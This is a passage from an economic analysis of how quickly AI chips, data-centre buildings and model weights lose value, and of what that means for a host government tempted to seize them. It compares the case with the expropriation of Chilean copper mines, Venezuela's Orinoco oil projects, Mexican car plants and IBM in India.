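Every chip that Andreessen Horowitz tracked rented for 9 to 143 per cent more than it would have if its rent had fallen in a straight line over six years. *Какая амортизация GPU?*, which uses a different tracker, Silicon Data, similarly reports that the H100's rent rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August.

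The direction of rental prices is clearer than their level. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53. Estimates for the B300 in late November ranged from about $7 to nearly $11 an hour. S&P Global Energy, which reports commodity prices and does not sell chips, has begun publishing daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, which may settle some of the disagreement. Even after the rise, an H100 rented for little more than a third of its peak rate.

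Mike Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said on its second-quarter earnings call that it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. That is nine years after the chip came out and beyond any book life in the table above. He had earlier said that a batch of H100s was rebooked immediately at 95 per cent of the original price when its contract expired.

Many of those who say that old chips keep their value sell or own them. CoreWeave's accounts depend on a six-year life for its chips. Nvidia sells the chips and, in mid-2025, owned about 7 per cent of CoreWeave. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, and SiliconANGLE, which defends a life of about five years, discloses that many of the companies it writes about are its sponsors or clients. These interests do not make the rents wrong. The A100 contract is stronger evidence than Intrator's general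 remarks about prices because the customer who agreed to it gains nothing from overstating the chip's value, though how much stronger depends on the contract's size and price.

Higher rents also reduce what an investor has at stake. Carpinelli and colleagues, who work at the Bank of Italy, estimate that a 72-chip Blackwell rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling, and that cloud companies' list prices for renting an equivalent rack are $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully rented rack would pay for itself in about a year. At the roughly $5 an hour that a B200 rented for in January, it would take about a year and a half. At either price, an investor whose rack was fully rented for two years before a seizure would lose future profit but would already have recovered the original outlay.

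### Resale prices

Resale prices that Cao and colleagues collected from eBay, however, suggest that AI chips lose value quickly. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory cost $12,000 when it came out in May 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026, a fall of 84 per cent. A V100 went from $10,000 in May 2018 to $60. Spread evenly over the years, these are continuous decay rates of about 32 per cent a year for the A100 and 65 per cent for the V100.

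On the curve that Cao and colleagues fitted, the A100 lost value unevenly, keeping about 73 per cent of its launch price after four years but only about 13 per cent after six. The early part of the curve is a guess, because the listings start three to four years after launch, as large owners do not sell chips in bulk while they are still using them. Elsewhere the researchers use a price of $5,800 for an A100, possibly for the version with twice the memory. They put a used H100 at $18,500, against roughly $32,000 for a new one in 2024, a fall of about a quarter a year.

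Much of the rent for an AI chip pays for its place in a working data centre, so rents and resale prices do not measure the same thing. At $1.35 an hour, rent would cover the price of a $1,900 A100 in two months and a $5,800 one in six. Nobody would sell at those prices if a chip could earn rent by itself, but it needs a server, a fast network, cooling, electricity and people who know how to run it. A cheap A100 is of little use to a buyer without these. A scarcity of places in working data centres can therefore push rents up while loose chips stay cheap. Timing matters too, since Cao and colleagues took their prices in March, when rents were low.

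A host that seized a data centre intact would get the chips already installed, so it would gain more than their resale price suggests, as long as it kept everything running in place. If it tried to sell the chips, it would find few buyers.

### Why old chips held their value, and what would end it

Working data-centre capacity was scarce in 2026. By August CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation. Customers who could not get new chips took older ones.

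Old buildings also helped old chips keep their value. Many data centres can supply and cool about 20 kilowatts per rack, which is plenty for A100s. Nvidia's latest Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so they cannot go into those halls until somebody rebuilds the power and cooling systems. Kshirsagar's argument that limited electricity makes old chips worthless therefore applies only where the owner can use the same electricity for new chips. Elsewhere, renting out the A100s is better than leaving the hall unused.

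Old chips also do more useful work than they did when new. Alpine Macro's analysts say that software improvements have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and newer models get more done on the same hardware. A larger number of old chips can often replace a smaller number of new ones for running models, as opposed to training them. SiliconANGLE describes a chip as moving to easier jobs as it ages, from training models in its first two years to answering users' requests and then to bulk work that can wait.

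Most of these conditions could change. Kshirsagar argues that AI chips have a short life because new ones could swamp the market for old ones, which is far smaller than Nvidia's yearly sales of AI hardware. He compares this with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25 to 30 per cent of their value a year. If power stations, grid connections and new data halls catch up with orders, customers will no longer need to settle for an A100. A fall in demand for AI services would have the same effect.

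Rents for some AI chips showed early signs of falling in late 2026. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity to other AI companies, cut its prices for smaller Blackwell clusters by 20 to 35 per cent. Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour when the going rate was $6.53. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract rents for B300s fell by 10 per cent in November. Musk, who has chips to rent out, replied that prices for large, well-connected clusters were still rising. Rents for the older H100 and H200 were also rising in late November, so the weakness was mainly in the newest chips.

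Government policy also moved prices that month. On 16 November the United States barred Chinese firms from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which many had been doing in Southeast Asia. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), cancelled orders then put used B300 systems on the market outside China, and multi-year rents there for some advanced chips reportedly fell by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. It also cites resellers in China who told the *South China Morning Post* that a server with eight B300s cost about $3 million, nearly 50 per cent more than a few months earlier and two and a half to four times the American price. One reseller said the five-year-old A100 was among the best options left.

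A host that seized chips and then lost its suppliers would be more like the Chinese buyers than like CoreWeave. Every chip it held would become harder to replace, and so more valuable to it, even as the world price fell. For the host, the chips would then depreciate at close to their rate of physical failure, around 10 per cent a year. In the earlier example, a patient host would need about 40 per cent of the yield, instead of 18 per cent, to leave such chips alone. The Chinese prices also show how much buyers will pay when they cannot get new chips legally, and therefore how much a host would lose by driving its suppliers away. The contributors' threat to withhold new chips can therefore remain strong even when seized chips lose value slowly for the host.

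### Buildings, power and grid connections

The rest of a data centre ages much more slowly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a Blackwell rack costs $4.5 million, with about two-thirds going on the server itself and a third on land, buildings, electrical systems and cooling. Kshirsagar reports that the consulting firm McKinsey expects 60 per cent of AI infrastructure spending over five years to go on computing hardware, 25 per cent on power and cooling and 15 per cent on construction. Bank of America put the share for equipment at 80 per cent.

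In October 2026 Microsoft raised the book life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25, citing its experience with them. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* (2026) calls the change convenient for Microsoft's accounts and contrasts it with a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, which found an average life of 11.3 years. These two lifespans imply a loss of between 4 and 9 per cent of value a year. Transformers and power lines commonly last several decades, and a grid connection may even gain value while electricity is the bottleneck.

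A data centre's shell loses value faster for some uses than for others. A hall that can cool only 20 kilowatts per rack is already obsolete for the newest chips, though its foundations and grid connection are still useful. Refitting it requires liquid-cooling equipment and specialists, which contributors can withhold even from a host that owns the building.

Chips lose value faster than the site, so without reinvestment the site makes up a growing share of the project's value. Suppose the chips lose 32 per cent of their value a year and the site 6 per cent. If the chips were two-thirds of the original cost, the site would be worth more than the chips in less than three years. If they were 80 per cent, it would take a little over five. Most of the remaining value would then be in the site, which the host could always keep.

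### Models

A model loses value as competitors overtake it, not because it wears out. A copy of its weights will give answers of the same quality in ten years as it does today, provided there is still hardware to run it.

Rivals quickly overtake frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and nine months passed before Google claimed to have beaten it with Gemini Ultra. Over the next nine months, Anthropic and OpenAI released four models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview), each with test results that put it ahead of its rivals. These were the developers' own comparisons, which tend to favour the newest product, but they suggest that by 2024 a lead lasted two or three months.

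In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average since 2023, according to an index that combines many tests. A thief who copied a newly released frontier model would therefore be, on average, about three months ahead of someone who waited for a free one. The lead would be longer if the stolen model was unreleased or if open-weight developers fell further behind. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that American limits on computing could stretch the gap between releases at Moonshot AI, a Chinese open-weight developer, from six months to 12 or more. A host that had lost its chip suppliers would have the same trouble training a successor to the model it had seized.

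The price of a fixed level of AI ability falls even faster. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the cost of matching a given test score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, work that cost $1,000 would cost $20 a year later. Seized weights would therefore save the seizer very little money after a year or two, as long as it could still buy AI services.

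An old model is still useful to a seizer that does not have to compete. The DumpsterCluster ran models well behind the frontier for a year, on chips that were even further behind, and a government can keep using the model it has to translate documents or search police files. But a model used against an opponent, for example to find flaws in computer systems, has to keep up with the opponent's newer model. So a seizer that wants to sell or compete will depend on the contributors again within months, while one that wants a tool for its own administration may not need them for years.

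The table gives decay rates as a percentage of remaining value per year, as in the earlier calculations. A rate of 390 per cent halves the value in about two months.

| Asset | Decay rate (% a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, physical failure | About 10; 33 to 100 if the Google architect is right | Meta's 2024 fault count; the architect's life of one to three years |
| Chips, resale price | 25 to 65 | Used H100, A100 and V100 prices from Cao and colleagues |
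| Chips, rental price | Below zero in 2026; about 30 for the H100 since its peak | Ornn Data, Silicon Data and EconoTimes; the peak of over $8 an hour in 2023 |
| Chips, in company accounts | 17 to 25 of the original cost | Book lives of six to four years |
| Chips, for a host that cannot buy new ones | 10 to 35 | Estimate, from the failure rate up to the fall in the A100's resale price |
| Buildings | 4 to 9 | Microsoft's 25 years; the Uptime Institute's average of 11.3 |
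| Power and cooling equipment in the halls | 5 to 15 | Estimate: ages like the building, but new racks may force an early refit |
| Land and grid connection | 0 to 3 | Estimate: service lives of several decades, and scarce power |
| Model, as the best available | Lead gone in two to nine months | Developers' releases and test results, 2023 to 2024 |
| Model, cost of matching its ability | 220 to 680, median 390 | Epoch AI's price falls of 9 to 900 times a year |
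| Model, for a fixed task with no opponent | Near 0 | Weights do not wear out; limited by the hardware that runs them |

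## Copper in Chile and oil in Venezuela

Chile took the assets of copper companies and Venezuela took those of oil companies, although the oil companies should have been much safer if the need for reinvestment protects investors. The pits, smelters and railways of a copper mine last for decades, but an oil well in Venezuela's Orinoco Belt loses perhaps a fifth of its flow each year, so its operator has to keep drilling to maintain output. The difference between the two cases appeared only years later.

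### The bargains over Chilean copper

In the 1950s, two American companies mined most of Chile's copper. Anaconda owned Chuquicamata, a huge open pit in the northern desert, and Kennecott owned El Teniente, an underground mine in the Andes south of Santiago. Copper accounted for more than half of Chile's export income.

In the early 1950s the Chilean state controlled copper sales and made the companies buy pesos for local wages at a very poor exchange rate. The companies responded by investing little, and Chile's share of the world market shrank. In 1955 the government gave way and passed a law, the *Nuevo Trato* ("new deal"), that cut taxes for companies that produced more. Anaconda then built a new mine, El Salvador, which opened in 1959. After Anaconda had spent the money, the terms for the companies worsened again.

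| Year | Terms | State's ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1955 | State control of sales, poor exchange rate | None |
| 1955 | Profits tax of 50%, plus a surtax of 25% that fell as output rose | None |
| Early 1960s | Extra surcharges; Kennecott paid over 80% of its profits, Anaconda about 60% | None |
| 1967 | Kennecott's tax cut to about 44% in return for selling a majority | 51% of El Teniente; 25% of Exótica, a new Anaconda mine |
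| 1970 | Extra tax when the copper price was high | Also 51% of Chuquicamata and El Salvador, the rest to follow |
| 1971 | Nationalisation | All of the large mines |

Moran (1975), in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence*, explains the shift, much as Vernon does, as a change in the balance of power between the companies and the state. Chile trained engineers, as well as tax officials and copper economists who could judge what the companies earned and could afford to give up. The companies' threat to stop investing, which had worked in 1955, lost force as Chileans came to believe they could run the mines themselves. Moran also stresses that Chileans resented depending on decisions foreigners made elsewhere, which made control attractive apart from the income.

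In Moran's account, Chilean conservatives had long protected the companies and were their last defenders, but turned against them when the United States backed a land reform that threatened the conservatives' estates. In July 1971, under the socialist president Salvador Allende, Congress unanimously approved nationalisation. Allende then calculated that the two companies had earned $774 million in "excess" profits since 1955, counting anything above 12 per cent a year as excess, and deducted this from their compensation, which left nothing to pay.

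Kennecott still came out better than Anaconda, relative to what it had risked. When it sold 51 per cent of El Teniente for $80 million, it lent the money back for an expansion and had the American government insure the loan. It also sold long-term contracts for the extra copper to customers in Europe and Japan, and sold banks there the right to collect on some of those contracts. Seizing the mine would therefore hurt creditors on three continents. Allende's government agreed to repay the loan even while it refused other compensation. Anaconda had put more of its own money into Chile and refused to sell a majority until 1969, when it had much less bargaining power. The military government that overthrew Allende in 1973 agreed the next year to pay Anaconda about $253 million and Kennecott about $68 million, but it kept the mines.

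Output from Chile's large copper mines rose every year, from about 541,000 tonnes in 1970 to 571,000 in 1971, 593,000 in 1972, 615,000 in 1973 and 763,000 in 1974. Part of the increase came from expansions that the companies had begun before 1971. The state benefited less from the mines than one would expect from the tonnage, because many engineers and supervisors left, American spare parts became harder to get and the copper price fell by about a quarter in 1971. But the companies had no way to stop the mines from working.

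Tomz and Wright (2008) argue in *Sovereign Theft* that the gains from seizure can be large when what the investor brought, such as the training of local workers, stays behind. By 1971 Chileans did most of the technical work at the large mines, so foreign companies could withhold mainly the money for new ones. Losing that investment did hurt Chile. Escondida, the first giant new mine under foreign management, opened only in 1990, nineteen years after the nationalisation, but the governments of the 1970s did not have to answer for the delay.

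### Why Orinoco oil should have been safer

The Orinoco Belt in eastern Venezuela holds extra-heavy crude, which is denser than water and almost too thick to flow. Producers drain it through long horizontal wells and thin it with a diluent, either a light oil or naphtha, so that it can move through a pipeline. Upgraders, which resemble refineries and cost billions of dollars, turn it into a lighter crude that ordinary refineries can use. An upgrader stays on the site for decades, but producers must keep drilling new wells and supplying diluent. If output falls by a fifth a year without drilling, about half is left after three years.

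In the 1990s Venezuela lacked the money and some of the technology to do this alone, so it invited foreign companies into four projects with the state oil company, PDVSA. The foreign companies bore most of the risk. To attract them, the government set the royalty, its cut of the value of the oil produced, at 1 per cent for the early years and taxed profits at 34 per cent.

Once the upgraders were running and the oil price had begun to climb, the government raised the royalty to 16.7 per cent in 2004. In 2006 it added an extraction tax that brought the combined rate to a third, and in 2007 it raised the tax on profits to 50 per cent. The companies accepted these increases, which closely follow Vernon's sequence.

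The government had little basis for claiming that it needed a larger share to make it worth leaving the oil companies alone. Opp cites a 2006 study that found a productivity gap of up to 50 per cent between Venezuela's national oil company, PDVSA, and private ones. In the model of seizure above, a host that runs the assets half as well and loses 20 per cent of output a year should leave them alone for about 17 per cent of the yield if it is patient, or about 36 per cent if it discounts at 50 per cent a year. If the oil sold for $80 a barrel and cost $20 to produce, the royalty, extraction tax and profits tax would already have given the state about 70 per cent of what remained after costs, before counting PDVSA's own shares.

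### The 2007 takeover

In February 2007 President Hugo Chávez ordered the projects to become joint companies in which the state held at least 60 per cent. PDVSA took over operations on 1 May, and the oil companies had until late June to accept. Opp quotes the deputy oil minister, Bernard Mommer, on such contracts: "The Government can promise you whatever it wants - it is not binding."

| Project | Foreign partners before | State share before | State share after | Partners who stayed |
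|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrozuata | ConocoPhillips | 49.9% | 100% | None |
| Cerro Negro | ExxonMobil, BP | 41.7% | 83.3% | BP |
| Sincor | Total, Statoil | 38% | 60% | Total, Statoil |
| Hamaca | ConocoPhillips, Chevron | 30% | 70% | Chevron |

ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused the new terms and left. Rafael Ramírez, then the oil minister, still maintains that their trouble came only from that refusal. Caracas Chronicles' *Big Oil in Little Venice* (2026), written by a lawyer who worked on oil cases, points out that the government had applied its new oil law to contracts that predated it.

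The model's prediction failed mainly because it assumed that every contributor would stop investing after a seizure, and four of the six did not. They had already invested billions of dollars and would have recovered little by leaving, and a minority share was still worth having while the oil price kept rising. PDVSA also found other partners and lenders. China alone lent Venezuela tens of billions of dollars from 2007 onward, to be repaid in oil, and its national oil company expanded production in the Orinoco. The government could therefore take control of the projects without losing most of the reinvestment, partly because rival suppliers weakened the deterrent, as they do in the model.

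The takeover raised the state's average share of the four projects by about 38 percentage points. The projects could produce about 600,000 barrels a day, so the increase came to about 230,000 barrels a day. At $80 a barrel and the taxes then in force, each of those barrels would have earned a foreign partner about $17 after costs. By this rough estimate, the state's immediate gain was about $1.4 billion a year, or $10 billion over seven years.

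The companies went to international arbitration to recover their losses. ExxonMobil claimed up to $10 billion. A tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration centre awarded it $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review annulled part of the award, and a new tribunal set it at $985.5 million in 2023. *ExxonMobil Eyes Return to Venezuela Under Post-US-Bombing Hydrocarbons Framework*, published by Orinoco Tribune, an outlet sympathetic to the Chávez movement, reports that an American appeals court upheld enforcement in April 2026. ConocoPhillips won about $12 billion in several proceedings, most of which is still unpaid according to Infobae's *Exxon y ConocoPhillips negocian garantías para regresar a Venezuela* (2026). Simson's *Venezuela Must Face ConocoPhillips $8.5B Enforcement Suit* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 a court in Singapore rejected Venezuela's claim of sovereign immunity against the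 largest of these awards. Prompt payment of the awards would have cancelled the estimated gain from the takeover, but nearly two decades later the companies have still not collected most of the money.

### What happened to Venezuela's output

Sources differ on Venezuela's oil output. For 1998, the year before Chávez took office, EFE's *La producción petrolera de Venezuela mantiene el crecimiento* (2026) gives 3.1 million barrels a day, while the Elcano Royal Institute's *Venezuela's oil* gives almost 3.5 million. The yearly averages below are approximate and in line with the lower figure. Prices are for Brent crude, the international benchmark.

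| Year | Output (million barrels a day) | Oil price ($ a barrel) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.1 | 13 | |
| 2001 | 2.9 | 24 | |
| 2002 | 2.6 | 25 | Strike at PDVSA begins in December |
| 2003 | 2.3 | 29 | PDVSA dismisses about 18,000 staff |
| 2004–06 | 2.5–2.6 | 38–65 | Higher royalties |
| 2007 | 2.4 | 72 | Takeover |
| 2008–10 | 2.3–2.4 | 62–97 | |
| 2011–14 | 2.4 | 99–112 | |
| 2015 | 2.4 | 52 | |
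| 2016 | 2.2 | 44 | Service companies cut back over unpaid bills |
| 2017 | 1.9 | 54 | US financial sanctions in August |
| 2018 | 1.4 | 71 | |
| 2019 | 0.8 | 64 | US oil sanctions in January; power cuts in March |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 42 | Pandemic; sanctions on traders |
| 2021 | 0.6 | 71 | |
| 2022 | 0.7 | 101 | US licence for Chevron in November |
| 2023 | 0.7 | 82 | |
| 2024–25 | 0.9 | 69–81 | |

The strike did lasting damage before any foreign company had lost its project. Managers and engineers at PDVSA stopped work in December 2002 to force Chávez out, and he dismissed almost half of the company's workforce. Output recovered only to about 2.6 million barrels a day, some 300,000 below its 2001 level. PDVSA's own fields must have lost more than that, because the new Orinoco projects were adding oil in the same years. Chile had kept its skilled staff, but Venezuela dismissed many of its own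 four years before it took over running the upgraders.

Venezuela's production stayed at about 2.4 million barrels a day from the takeover until 2015, partly because the remaining partners and the Chinese company kept working in the Orinoco while PDVSA's older fields declined. Canada's oil sands, which produce a similar kind of oil and faced the same prices, roughly doubled their output between 2007 and 2015, to about 2.4 million barrels a day. Venezuela had larger reserves, so it seems fair to attribute some of the difference in growth to lost reinvestment, though how much is a guess. After 2007, PDVSA had to finance a larger part of every joint project while the government was also using PDVSA's income to pay for social programmes and businesses outside oil.

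The fall in the oil price in late 2014 exposed problems at PDVSA that the high price had hidden. The company could not pay its contractors, who withdrew drilling rigs and crews. By mid-2017 output had fallen by nearly half a million barrels a day. American financial sanctions began only in August of that year, so they cannot have caused that part of the decline.

From then until January 2019 output fell by about another 800,000 barrels a day, and the causes are hard to separate. The sanctions barred American lenders from new PDVSA debt when the company badly needed credit. In late 2017 the government also put a general with no oil experience in charge of PDVSA, and hyperinflation drove out staff whose wages had become worthless. The oil price was rising again, so it cannot explain the fall. Neighbouring Colombia, which faced the same prices without sanctions or an exodus of engineers, held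 its output steady in 2018.

The oil sanctions of January 2019 cut Venezuela off from its main market and from American diluent. Output then fell from about 1.15 million barrels a day to an average of 500,000 in 2020, though power cuts and the pandemic also contributed. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela Oil Sector* dates the lowest point to September 2020 and lists corruption, mismanagement and sanctions among the causes, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

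Diluent's role in what followed is the best evidence that continuing supply matters. Eurasia Review's *Venezuela Energy Profile* attributes part of the recovery to diluent from Iran, technical help from China's national oil company, and naphtha that Chevron shipped in after Washington eased its sanctions. The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, found that a shortage of diluent pushed output down again in September 2023. Chevron's own ventures rose to 135,000 barrels a day that year. Withholding inputs was therefore a powerful threat, but it took a government to carry it out. Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP had all decided in 2007 that they were better off continuing, and Washington imposed its sanctions over Venezuela's elections and human rights record, not the 2007 takeover.

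### The terms for coming back

The state had begun to make concessions to investors long before the companies returned. From 2018 it offered some investors contracts that paid them in a share of the oil. A 2020 law, written to get around the sanctions, gave these contracts a legal basis. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, and within weeks the interim government of Delcy Rodríguez rewrote the oil law.

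Mayer Brown's *Venezuela Transforms Hydrocarbons Sector with New Hydrocarbons Law Amendment* (2026) describes the changes to Venezuela's oil law. The ministry may now let a minority partner run a joint company, sell its oil directly and hold its bank accounts abroad. Private companies may also produce oil under a contract with PDVSA, at their own cost and risk, in return for a share of output. The amendment repealed Chávez's 2007 decree on the Orinoco projects. But when a contract ends, everything the company has built still passes to the state without payment.

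| | Orinoco projects in the 1990s | After 2007 | 2026 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's minimum share in a joint company | None; 30% to 49.9% in practice | 60% | 50.1%, or none under a production contract |
| Royalty and related tax on output | 1% at first | One third | 20% for new fields, 25% for extra-heavy oil, up to 35% for producing fields |
| Tax on profits | 34% | 50% | 50%, or 34% for new fields |
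| International arbitration | Yes | Venezuela left the World Bank's centre in 2012 | Allowed, with conditions |

Cleary Gottlieb's *Venezuela's Oil Reform Efforts* (2026), a law firm's note to American investors, cautions them about these terms. The ministry can adjust taxes and contracts to restore a project's "economic equilibrium". This clause is meant to protect investors but could equally be used against them. Investors who insist on international arbitration lose one of the grounds for requesting lower taxes. In May the chief executive of ConocoPhillips called the reforms "not sufficient to attract a whole lot of investment".

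ExxonMobil has been just as careful. NPR's *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Darren Woods, called Venezuela "uninvestable" in January. On 9 November the company signed a memorandum with PDVSA to look at possible projects, without committing to any. According to Orinoco Tribune, the memorandum leaves out the unpaid award. ConocoPhillips says that any return must include a way to recover what Venezuela owes it. The Italian company Eni kept working in the country, and Offshore Engineer's *Eni's Venezuela Expansion Opens Path to Recover $2.3B Debt* (2026) reports that a new agreement has improved its chances of collecting what it is owed. Suing for the money has become harder because an American executive order shields Venezuelan oil revenue in US Treasury accounts from creditors.

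The reopening followed a military operation, so it is weak evidence that withholding investment eventually makes a host government accept investors' terms. MarineLink's *Trump says Exxon will Re-Enter Venezuela* describes a pact over 17 oilfields, to be run by an American company in which the Pentagon plans to hold 35 per cent. American officials say the company will take over some fields that Chinese companies and a Russian firm used to control. These firms had replaced Western investors and turned out to be no better protected.

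Chevron gained most from staying. The Rio Times' *Chevron Targets 300,000 Barrels in Venezuela* (2026) reports that Chevron expects its ventures to reach 300,000 barrels a day by the end of 2026 and 600,000 by 2031, with $7 billion of planned investment. In November, Chevron exported 325,000 barrels a day, a third of the national total, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Oil Exports Fall to 9-Month Low* (2026).

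### When the cost arrived

Venezuela took the Orinoco projects in 2007, and output began to fall nine years later, in 2016. A government that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year values a loss nine years away at about 42 per cent of the full amount. The impatient host in the model, which discounts at 50 per cent, values it at under 3 per cent. Chávez died in March 2013, when oil sold for more than $100 a barrel and output had not yet begun to fall.

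The eventual loss was large. A million barrels a day at $50 is worth about $18 billion a year, more than the whole estimated gain from the takeover, although lost reinvestment may explain only part of the decline. By then the government had spent the oil income of the boom years and owed money to its lenders and contractors, so it could not pay others to do the drilling. It also could not reverse the damage quickly. EFE puts output at 1.224 million barrels a day in October 2026, up from 924,000 in January, while independent estimates for October are nearer 1.16 million. *Venezuela's upstream revival*, a July forecast by the consultancy Rystad Energy, put growth at only about 17 per cent between late 2025 and late 2028.

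Venezuela's government saw little reason to regret its seizures until long afterwards, because some partners kept drilling and the oil price rose enough to cover its mistakes. Slow ageing does not explain the delay, since the wells were losing about a fifth of their flow every year. Faster ageing alone would not remove either cause. A government that seized a data centre might also see little reason for regret until long afterwards if some suppliers stayed and rents for old chips were rising, as they were in 2026.

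## Computers in India and foreign-owned manufacturing

The Orinoco wells ran down quickly, but the oil they produced hardly changed. In much of manufacturing the product changes too, so a factory that a government seizes may be making something obsolete within a few years. If the need for reinvestment protects investors, foreign manufacturers should have lost less than miners and oil companies, and the makers of the fastest-changing products should have lost least.

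### Seizures by sector

Foreign manufacturers lost less. Kobrin's list of forced divestments in developing countries, as Opp reports it, contains 563 acts between 1960 and 1979. An act covers all the firms that one government forced out of one industry in one year. Thomas and Worrall cite 1978 figures showing that about two-thirds of foreign direct investment in developing countries was in manufacturing and only an eighth in extraction, so manufacturers' lower risk in these records did not come from having little to seize.

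Seizures became rare after the late 1970s and more frequent again from the mid-1990s. *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments*, which extends Kobrin's records to 2006, finds that mining and oil were still the most exposed sectors and that seizures tracked mineral prices. A government may take a copper mine because copper is expensive that year, because its own engineers can run the mine (Opp's explanation) or because the mine will last for decades, and counts by sector cannot separate these reasons. They also leave out governments that demanded a larger share without forcing investors out.

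Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, looked for these smaller losses. He surveyed American manufacturers of roughly Fortune 500 size that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, excluding oil and mining companies and industries that mainly export, such as aircraft. His sample covered 563 subsidiaries in 49 countries (the number of seizures is also 563, by coincidence).

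Kobrin judged the outcome of each bargain by the share of the subsidiary that the American parent owned. Host governments often insisted on local partners. In a survey he cites, 57 per cent of companies with joint ventures in developing countries gave government pressure as a reason for having a partner, compared with 17 per cent in developed countries. Ownership is still an imperfect measure because it doesn't show what each side wanted. A 60 per cent share is close to what the host asked for if the company wanted the whole subsidiary and the host wanted it to have half, but it is a good result for the company if the company wanted 66 per cent and the host wanted it to have 40.

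He concluded that bargaining power decided the terms in manufacturing, as it did in mining, but did not steadily shift towards the host country. It could do so where the technology was mature. Where technology kept changing and companies ran their factories as parts of a worldwide network, the companies lost bargaining power very slowly and might even gain it. Vernon had allowed for this in 1971, when he wrote that companies recovered their early advantage if an industry's technology became more demanding.

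This is the best statistical support for the claim about AI, but it has weaknesses. Kobrin compared subsidiaries instead of following each bargain through time, so the bargains' slow obsolescence is an inference. Some ownership shares also reflected little more than when the company arrived. Most foreign food companies in Mexico, for example, had set up before a 1973 law limited foreign ownership to 49 per cent in most industries. Companies' worldwide networks may also have protected them as much as their technology did, because a host that took over one factory would cut it off from its customers and suppliers. A data centre that serves local users depends less on such a network.

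### Cars in Mexico

In Mexico's car industry, bargaining power shifted towards the foreign companies. Bennett and Sharpe (1979), in *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power*, follow the negotiations that created the industry. When President Adolfo López Mateos took office in December 1958, companies imported cars whole or assembled them from imported kits. His government wanted them to make a large part of each car in Mexico. It also wanted to limit the industry to a few firms, because the market was too small for many factories to run efficiently.

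Mexico's government secured local manufacture through a 1962 rule on local content, but the companies defeated its attempt to limit how many of them could operate there. European and Japanese makers were moving into Latin America, where American companies had dominated, and none of the big producers wanted to be shut out. Mexico therefore had plenty of companies willing to invest, which should have strengthened its bargaining position, but it could not choose among them.

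From 1969, according to *Transnational Corporations, Export Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade*, Mexico required the car companies to make up for the parts they imported by exporting automotive products. The results in 1974 and 1975 were disappointing, and a decree of June 1977 raised the required exports. Bennett and Sharpe (1979), in *Transnational Corporations And The Political Economy Of Export Promotion*, explain that such orders were hard to enforce because much of the trade was between branches of the same company, so a foreign head office decided what a Mexican factory could sell abroad. In their 1985 book, *Transnational Corporations Versus The State*, they conclude that the government softened some effects of the companies' strategies but that new kinds of dependence kept limiting its choices.

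Changes in the car companies' technology also helped them. They competed through yearly model changes and a full range of models, which small producers could not afford. American car makers fell from nine to four in the two decades after the Second World War, and by 1973 eight companies made about 85 per cent of the world's cars. A Mexican who took over a seized factory would soon have needed a new model, which very few companies could have supplied.

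### IBM's old computers

In the 1960s IBM looked at least as secure in India as the car companies did in Mexico. It had arrived in the early 1950s and supplied nearly three-quarters of the computers installed there between 1960 and 1972. Grieco (1982), in *Between dependency and autonomy*, calls data processing the most dynamic manufacturing industry, judged by the share of revenue spent on research.

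Little of that research reached India. IBM's main product there was the 1401, a model from about 1960. IBM imported used machines, rebuilt them in Bombay and leased them to Indian customers. Scroll.in gives the rent as 850,000 rupees a year, including maintenance and an engineer who helped the customer program the machine. *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987) reports the government's complaint that IBM brought the machines in at very low book values and then charged its standard worldwide rent. According to Business Today, IBM's defence was that it wanted India to progress in computing step by step.

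A parliamentary committee accused IBM of defrauding the country, but IBM's reported profits were small. Negandhi and Palia (1987), in *The Changing Multinational Corporation*, put them at about $5 million over 25 years, on an investment of $8 million. IBM also charged its Indian branch for a share of head-office costs and research, which the government regarded as hidden profit, so the reported figure may understate what IBM earned in India.

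The government was partly responsible for the old machines. In April 1968 IBM applied for a licence to make 67 computers of its newer System/360 series in India. Officials objected to IBM's full ownership of its Indian business and never granted the licence, though IBM improved its offer several times.

The Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973, in force from January 1974, gave the government more power over foreign owners. Those who owned trading companies or manufacturers with simple technology had to reduce their share to 40 per cent. They could keep 51 per cent of a mixed business, 74 per cent of one that used advanced technology, and all of one that only exported. A company that brought in its latest technology could therefore keep more of its business. In November 1975 the Reserve Bank of India put IBM in the 40 per cent group, because 70 to 80 per cent of its Indian revenue came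 from leasing, service bureaus and the manufacture of punched cards. The bank gave IBM two years to comply.

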